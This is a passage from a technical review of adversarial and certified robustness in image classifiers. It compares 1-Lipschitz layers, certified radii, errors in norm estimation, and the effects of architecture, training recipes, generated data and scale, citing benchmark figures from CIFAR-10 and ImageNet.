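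### Certified accuracy and its cost

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, gave seven layers the same architecture, loss and training time of 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They tuned each combination of layer and network size with 16 random searches. For each layer, the table shows the network size with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 (accuracy in per cent):

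| Layer | Clean | Certified | Cost compared with an ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 74.6 | 61.5 | Much slower training, no extra cost afterwards |
| Cayley | 74.2 | 61.1 | Much slower training, more memory |
| LOT | 76.6 | 64.6 | Much slower training; largest network exceeded 80 GB |
| AOL | 73.7 | 61.5 | Similar training time in small networks, no extra cost afterwards |
| SLL | 75.3 | 62.8 | Similar training time in small networks, slower afterwards |
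| CPL | 76.8 | 65.2 | Slightly slower training, two convolutions per layer |
| SOC | 76.9 | 66.3 | About three times slower training, several convolutions per layer |

The best and worst layers were only about five points apart. Layers with a built-in path past the convolution (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better. Exact orthogonality gave no clear advantage, since CPL isn't orthogonal but did better than BCOP and Cayley. The ranking also varied by dataset. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, CPL had the highest certified accuracy (82.4%), but SOC (78.4%) did worse than BCOP (80.1%).

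Larger networks and longer training have since raised the figures. Hu and colleagues compiled these CIFAR-10 results, all without artificially generated training images:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (BRO layers) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
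| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet grows from 0.6 points at 36/255 to 3.4 points at 108/255. AOL does best at the largest radius and worst on clean images, so ranking methods at a single radius can be misleading. With generated images added to the training data, seven earlier methods reached 76.4% to 78.3% at 36/255, while the largest LipNeXt reached 81.7%, with 92.7% clean accuracy.

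The ImageNet results use two radii, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each. Training time is in minutes per pass through the images on eight H100 processors:

| Network | Parameters | Minutes | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | – | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
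| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

LiResNet, an earlier design, estimates each block's Lipschitz constant during training and penalises large values. LipNeXt leads LiResNet by eight points at radius 1 but has about 40 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer design. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a much smaller BRONet trained with generated images.

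The training times are better evidence for the design. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took less time per pass than a BRONet with 86 million. BRO's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which graphics processors handle less efficiently in training. LipNeXt uses ordinary matrix multiplications and trains stably at low numerical precision.

### The size of the certified radius

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is much smaller than the usual attack radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞, although the number looks larger. If a CIFAR-10 attacker changes all 3,072 colour values by the same amount $t$, the perturbation has a length of $t\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4\,t$. It stays within the certified radius only if

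$$t\;\le\;\frac{36/255}{\sqrt{3072}}\;\approx\;\frac{0.65}{255}$$

The certificate covers every ℓ∞ attack only up to a radius of 0.65/255, which is about a twelfth of the usual 8/255 and less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. It covers changing one colour value by 36 steps, 20 values by eight steps each, or 1,296 values by one step each, but not all 3,072 values by one step each.

Certifying all ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255 in this way would require a score gap of 2.46, so certified accuracies at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 are not comparable with robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Even in ℓ2, the usual attack radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is more than three times 36/255 and slightly larger than 108/255.

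The same ℓ2 radius also allows less change per pixel in a larger image. On a 224×224 colour image, a radius of 36/255 allows a uniform change of only 0.09/255. A radius of 1 allows 0.66/255, about the same as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. ImageNet results at radius 1 are therefore more comparable to the main CIFAR-10 benchmark than those at 36/255. The best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 is 22.4%.

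A certificate with a small radius still rules out every attack within that radius, including attacks nobody has invented. Each image also gets its own radius, so a user can be more cautious about images whose radius is very small. But the guarantee does not cover the perturbations used in standard ℓ∞ tests.

### Lost accuracy and limited expressiveness

1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. The best LipNeXt has 57% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while an ordinary ResNet-50 has about 76%. Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy further. The same LipNeXt design drops from 57.0% to 41.0% when Hu and colleagues train it for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255. *LipKernel* (2024) found that clean accuracy also fell in smaller networks as the Lipschitz bound became stricter.

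A classifier can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. Any classifier with two classes can be expressed as a score equal to the image's distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the image by a length $r$ changes this score by at most $r$, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. Its sign gives the same answers as the original classifier, so accuracy is unchanged, but the certificates will be small for images close to the boundary.

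In practice, the available layers may be unable to represent such a function, or training may not find it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that these networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising to new images. It proposes activations with an N-shaped graph, which can represent functions that are difficult to represent with MaxMin.

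LipNeXt's results also suggest that limited capacity is part of the problem, since larger versions had higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, enlarging the model lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

### When the program breaks the proof

A certificate can be invalid if the program that computes it underestimates a layer's spectral norm. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate the norm, starts with a random pattern and repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose until the pattern approaches the one that the layer stretches most. It then measures how much the layer stretches the resulting pattern, so the estimate is never above the true norm and is often slightly below it.

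If a program divides the weights in each of 30 layers by a norm estimate that is 1% too small, the bound on how much the whole network can amplify a perturbation becomes 1.35 instead of 1. The certified radii could then be 35% too large. CPL estimates norms by power iteration, so its guarantee depends on running enough steps.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts from the layer's matrix, $G_0=M$, and repeatedly computes $G_{i+1}=G_i^\top G_i$. After $t$ steps,

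$$\|M\|\;\le\;\|G_t\|_F^{\,1/2^t}$$

For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bound is 2.24 at the start, 2.03 after one step and 2.001 after two. Stopping at any point is safe, because stopping early only makes the certificate smaller than it could be. The software library *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) uses the close relationship between this method and AOL to tighten AOL's rescaling.

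Approximate orthogonalisation has similar problems. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) notes in its technical appendix that Björck–Bowie iteration usually stops after about three steps in training and perhaps 15 afterwards. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's Newton method can produce non-orthogonal layers from unsuitable starting weights, even at 64-bit precision. They also cite an earlier finding that SOC's shortened series can break the 1-Lipschitz bound.

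Programming mistakes can make these guarantees more inaccurate than approximation does. Boissin and colleagues tested published layers and found that the original code for the Householder activation, a generalisation of MaxMin, lacked a factor of $1/\sqrt2$, which made the activation's Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. For ten such activations in a row, multiplying the constants would give a bound of 32 instead of 1, although the actual amplification could be much smaller.

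Rounding can shift a layer's singular values away from 1 even when the formula is correct. The tests in *Orthogonium* accept differences of between 0.0001 and 0.005, depending on the method. If the largest singular value in each layer of a 32-layer network were 1.005, the bound on how much the layers together could amplify a perturbation would be 1.17. A careful certifier would compute an upper bound on each layer's norm after training and divide the certified radius by the product of these bounds.

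The scores also contain rounding errors, which matter most when the gap is barely wide enough. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* that earlier certification programs could approve images that were not safe. They wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and comes with a machine-checked proof of the program itself.

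## Comparisons of layer design with training, data and scale

Networks of 1-Lipschitz layers sacrifice some accuracy for provable robustness, whereas adversarial training offers no proof. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack used in training may miss the worst perturbation. It is still the standard way to make image networks robust, so a redesigned layer is most useful if it improves adversarially trained networks. Several studies have measured how much changes in architecture help, and the same kinds of test have measured the effects of more data, longer training and larger networks.

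### Residual networks at equal computation

Most research on adversarial training uses wide residual networks (WRN), which are built from ordinary 3×3 convolutions with a shortcut around every block of layers. In WRN-28-10, for example, 28 is the number of layers and 10 is the multiplier for the number of channels.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to find out which parts of the design matter. They combined the best choices in a family called RobustResNets. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The two networks in each row need about the same computation, given in billions of operations per image:

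| Computation | Standard network | Its accuracy | RobustResNet accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | WRN-28-10 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | WRN-34-12 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 3.5 |
| 19 | WRN-46-14 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 |
| 39 | WRN-70-16 | 52.8 | 56.3 | 3.5 |

The largest standard network uses more than seven times the computation of the smallest but scores only 1.1 points higher. With this training recipe, a better design helped more than a bigger network.

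In the largest network, the new block raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.8% to 60.5%, and hierarchical convolution accounted for 2.0 of the 3.7 points gained. Hierarchical convolution splits a layer's channels into groups, convolves each group separately, and passes each group's result to the next group's convolution. Later groups therefore respond to a wider area, although every kernel is still 3×3. Most of the remaining gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, an add-on that rescales each channel by a factor computed from the channel averages.

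Huang and colleagues also gained about 2 points by making the networks deeper and narrower and moving capacity out of the last stage, without changing the blocks.

These gains shrink when training improves. A stronger recipe, with longer training, averaged weights and images that combine pieces of two photographs, raised WRN-28-10 from 51.7% to 57.5%. The RobustResNet that uses the same amount of compute reached 59.4%, so its lead fell from 2.8 points to 1.9. For the largest pair of networks, the lead fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. With 500,000 extra training images, the small RobustResNet reached 63.7%, 0.9 points more than a WRN-28-10 from an earlier study. The figures for the standard networks in these later comparisons come from other research groups, so small differences in training could account for some of the change.

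### Larger gains on ImageNet

On ImageNet, architecture seems to matter more. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) modified residual networks by redistributing depth and width, reducing resolution more gradually in the first layers, adding squeeze-and-excitation, and replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 44.1% for ResNet-50, from 39.8% to 46.3% for ResNet-101, and from 42.0% to 48.9% for WRN-101-2.

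The networks in each pair have a similar number of parameters, except that the redesigned WRN-101-2 has fewer. They may still differ in computation, because the redesign moves parameters from the last stage to earlier ones, where feature maps are larger and the network applies each weight at more positions. Clean accuracy also rose by 4 to 6 points, so the redesigned networks are better classifiers in general as well as more robust.

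Peng and colleagues added the changes to ResNet-50 one after another, using a cheap form of adversarial training. They trained each version three times (accuracy in per cent):

| Network | Clean | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| + new depth and width | 57.9 | 33.9 |
| + gentler first layers | 58.0 | 34.9 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.2 | 36.4 |
| + SiLU | 62.0 | 39.7 |

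The gentler first layers are the only change to how the network convolves, and they account for 1.0 of the 9.1 points. This figure depends on the order in which the changes are added, since postponing one of the early reductions in resolution added 2.5 points when it was the only change. Replacing ReLU, which doesn't alter the convolutions, added more than 3 points both alone and in combination with the other changes.

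On CIFAR-10, the same principles raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Some rules don't transfer between the two datasets. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 and that ReLU usually did better than smooth activation functions under their basic recipe. Peng and colleagues trace the disagreement over squeeze-and-excitation to how strongly it compresses the channel averages. Strong compression reduces robustness, and the earlier tests had used more of it.

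### Overlapping windows in the first layer

Vision transformers and some recent convolutional networks first cut the image into separate patches. This patch-embedding layer is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width, so its windows don't overlap. Peng and colleagues tested 4×4 windows in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and reduced the stride from 4 to 1. Accuracy under PGD attacks rose with each reduction, from 31.7% to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%.

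In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the patches in three networks of comparable size and computation with a convolutional stem, a short series of 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2. ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-S is a vision transformer. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the transformer's layout but uses depthwise convolutions instead of attention, which transformers use to combine information from different patches.

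The basic recipe started from random weights and trained for 50 passes through the images. The full recipe started from a network already trained on clean images, distorted the training images heavily, and ran for 300 passes. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, in per cent, was:

| Network | Basic, patches | Basic, convolutional stem | Full, patches | Full, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
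| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 37.6 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 33.5 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 34.4 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

The stem added 0.5 to 2.6 points with basic training and 0.9 to 4.1 with the full recipe. Singh and colleagues gave the stem versions another 100 passes of clean training because pretrained weights existed only for the patch versions, and this may have inflated the stem's gains with the full recipe. The recipe itself added 11.5 to 13.7 points, more than the stem did for every network.

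The stem helped much more against attacks the network had not trained on. All training used ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, the stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% with basic training and from 38.0% to 48.4% with the full recipe. Anti-aliasing had a similar effect when Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba added it to ℓ∞ training. Both changes make the network reduce resolution less abruptly, which may explain the similar effect, although the stem also adds layers and activations.

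### Convolution against attention

The isotropic network allows a fairly direct test of whether convolution causes the fragility, because it differs from the transformer mainly in using convolution instead of attention. The two are within a point of each other in three of the four columns. The transformer leads by 2.2 points in the fourth, which uses the full recipe and the convolutional stem.

Whether ConvNeXt-T or ViT-S does better depends on the recipe and the attack. ConvNeXt-T leads by 5.3 points with patches and basic training, but by 1.4 points when both have the stem and the full recipe. In the second comparison, ViT-S does better under the unfamiliar attacks, with 50.4% against 48.4% for ℓ2 and 26.7% against 24.5% for ℓ1, which sums the sizes of all the pixel changes.

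ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S are both still far from robust. With the stem and the full recipe, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy falls from 72.7% on clean images to 49.5% under attack, and ViT-S's falls from 72.5% to 48.1%. ViT-S has no convolutions in its blocks, so removing them isn't enough to make a network robust. The theorems on random networks support this, since fully connected networks have adversarial examples at the same distance as convolutional ones.

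### Larger kernels

Huang and colleagues adversarially trained three-stage networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 kernels in each stage. Across all 64 combinations, networks with larger kernels were not generally more robust. The researchers suspected that the images were too small for larger kernels to help, so they enlarged the images. At 128×128 pixels, larger kernels had a noticeable advantage, especially on TinyImageNet, but accuracy under attack was lower than on the original images for every kernel size. They recommend keeping 3×3 kernels.

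This agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that wider kernels add very little after adversarial training.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports a more favorable result. It compares networks with very large kernels against typical convolutional networks and vision transformers on six ImageNet datasets, with tests that include hidden image regions and adversarial attacks. It concludes that large-kernel networks are at least as robust as transformers, so attention is not the only route to robustness. The two results are compatible, since a network can match a transformer and still be fragile. Comparing whole architectures also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the kernels, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the kernel size and left the other settings at their defaults.

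### Searching for a robust architecture

Because people may have overlooked the right design, some researchers used a program to search for it. Huang and colleagues compared three architectures found this way with the standard WRN-28-10, at nearly equal computation and with the same adversarial training. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.5% for RobNet, 51.4% for RACL, 52.9% for AdvRush and 51.7% for WRN-28-10. AdvRush therefore scored 1.2 points above WRN-28-10 and 1.5 points below the RobustResNet.

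Searches that use adversarial training cannot easily separate the contribution of the architecture from that of the training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, therefore used ordinary training throughout their search. Their program starts from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier search, and makes random changes to its layers, connections and training settings. It trains each variant for up to 30 minutes and keeps the best. Once accuracy on clean images is high enough, it scores each variant by

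$$F=\frac{17\,C\,A}{C+16A}$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM at 8/255. This is a weighted harmonic mean in which $C$ has 16 times the weight of $A$. The best variant had $C=0.875$ and $A=0.333$, which gives a score of 0.798.

After longer ordinary training, this network kept 47.9% of its correct answers under FGSM, compared with 39.7% for NSGA-Net. Under 20 steps of PGD at the same radius, it kept 0.13%. Grabinski and colleagues' anti-aliased networks showed the same contrast between one-step and multi-step attacks. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM in their search, knowing it would overstate robustness, because a stronger attack would have left nearly every candidate with a score close to zero and the search could not have told them apart. They say it would be misleading to call the result robust.

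After adversarial training, the new network was less accurate than NSGA-Net under ℓ∞ attacks. It classified 34.0% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, while NSGA-Net classified about 40% correctly with an eighth of the parameters. The paper's abstract gives 40% for the new network, but that figure counts only images it had classified correctly before the attack. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needs a different training recipe. Under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, however, the new network kept 71.0% of its correct answers, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net, so the search may have found a design that helps against attacks not used in training.

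### More images and larger networks

Extra training images have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than any change of layer. The images need not be photographs. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can learn from the CIFAR-10 training set and then produce millions of new examples. Peng and colleagues report these AutoAttack results at 8/255 for WRN-70-16, in per cent:

| Training images | Standard design | With the design changes | Gain from design |
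|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.2 | 52.1 | 1.9 |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.0 | 66.3 | 1.3 |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.7 | 71.1 | 0.4 |

The first million images come with a newer training recipe, so the jump of 14.8 points is not due to the images alone. The gain from design falls as the data grow, as it did for Huang and colleagues, but not for the smaller WRN-28-10, where the design changes added 3.5 points both with and without a million generated images. Better design may partly make up for a small network.

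In December 2022, the top six entries on the *RobustBench* leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 all used WRN-70-16 or the deeper WRN-106-16, according to Huang and colleagues. A redesigned WRN-70-16 from Peng and colleagues then took first place with 71.1% robust accuracy. WRN-94-16 later reached 73.7%, and Stalder and colleagues still treated it as the leading network in 2026. All of these are wide residual networks that keep ordinary 3×3 convolutions.

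In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained WRN-94-16 with 300 million generated images. They fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from network size and the number and quality of the images. The curves rise slowly and level off near 90%, and the researchers consider getting far beyond their 74% by scale alone impractical. In a small study, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. If that is right, the remaining gap is about 16 points rather than 26.

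### Training against common corruptions

For corruptions, too, the training images matter more than the layers tested so far. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Their measure is plain accuracy, averaged over corruptions and severities, so it differs from mCE. The last column leaves out the three kinds of noise, because some of the methods train on noise (all figures in per cent):

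| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean | All corruptions | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| BlurPool layers | 77.0 | 41.4 | 44.2 |
| Trained on painted images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Trained with AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Trained with adversarial noise and painted images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

AugMix chains several random distortions and mixes the results. In training with adversarial noise, a small second network learns to produce the noise that causes the most classification errors, while the classifier learns to classify the noisy images correctly. The noise can be correlated only between neighbouring pixels, so it can't form the image-wide patterns of an ordinary adversarial example.

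BlurPool, the only changed layer in the table, adds 2.2 points of accuracy on corrupted images, while the training methods add 6.0 to 13.4. Even training with plain Gaussian noise works well if the noise has the right strength, and it also helps with other kinds of corruption. Using a deeper network, ResNet-152, raises accuracy on corrupted images to 45.0%. These results are from 2020, but they compare layers and training methods on the same network and the same test, which later comparisons often don't.

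Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, although it had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 4 points on average. The drop probably reflects lower accuracy in general, because the network also lost about 15 points on clean images. A layer that helps adversarial training therefore won't necessarily help with fog or blur, so each kind of robustness needs to be tested separately.

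### The gains side by side

The table lists the main effects in percentage points of accuracy. Rows with the same letter share a dataset, a measure and, for attacks, a radius. Gains under different letters are not comparable, and even rows with the same letter differ in their starting networks and training recipes.

- **A:** CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ radius 8/255
- **B:** ImageNet, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ radius 4/255
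- **C:** ImageNet-C, accuracy averaged over corruptions

| Test | Change | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adversarial training of NSGA-Net | about +40 | Valentim and colleagues |
| A | New blocks, depth and width at equal computation | +2.8 to +3.5 | Huang and colleagues |
| A | Seven times the computation, same design | +1.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| A | Four design changes | +0.3 to +3.5 | Peng and colleagues |
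| A | 1 million generated images and a newer recipe | +13.2 to +14.8 | Peng and colleagues |
| A | 50 million generated images instead of 1 million | +5.7 | Peng and colleagues |
| B | Convolutional stem instead of patches | +0.5 to +4.1 | Singh and colleagues |
| B | Four design changes | +6.5 to +9.2 | Peng and colleagues |
| B | Clean pre-training, heavy augmentation, longer training | +11.5 to +13.7 | Singh and colleagues |
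| C | BlurPool layers | +2.2 | Rusak and colleagues |
| C | AugMix | +9.1 | Rusak and colleagues |
| C | Adversarial noise and painted images | +13.4 | Rusak and colleagues |
| C | ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50 | +5.8 | Rusak and colleagues |
| C | Adversarial training | −10.1 | Rusak and colleagues |

The starting value in the first row is zero because the PGD attack made the ordinarily trained network misclassify every image. In test B, Peng and colleagues used the full ImageNet validation set, while Singh and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 images.

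RConv-MK has no row because it was evaluated on mCE and accuracy under PGD instead. Certified accuracies also fit none of the letters because they are lower bounds on robust accuracy, usually for a small ℓ2 radius.
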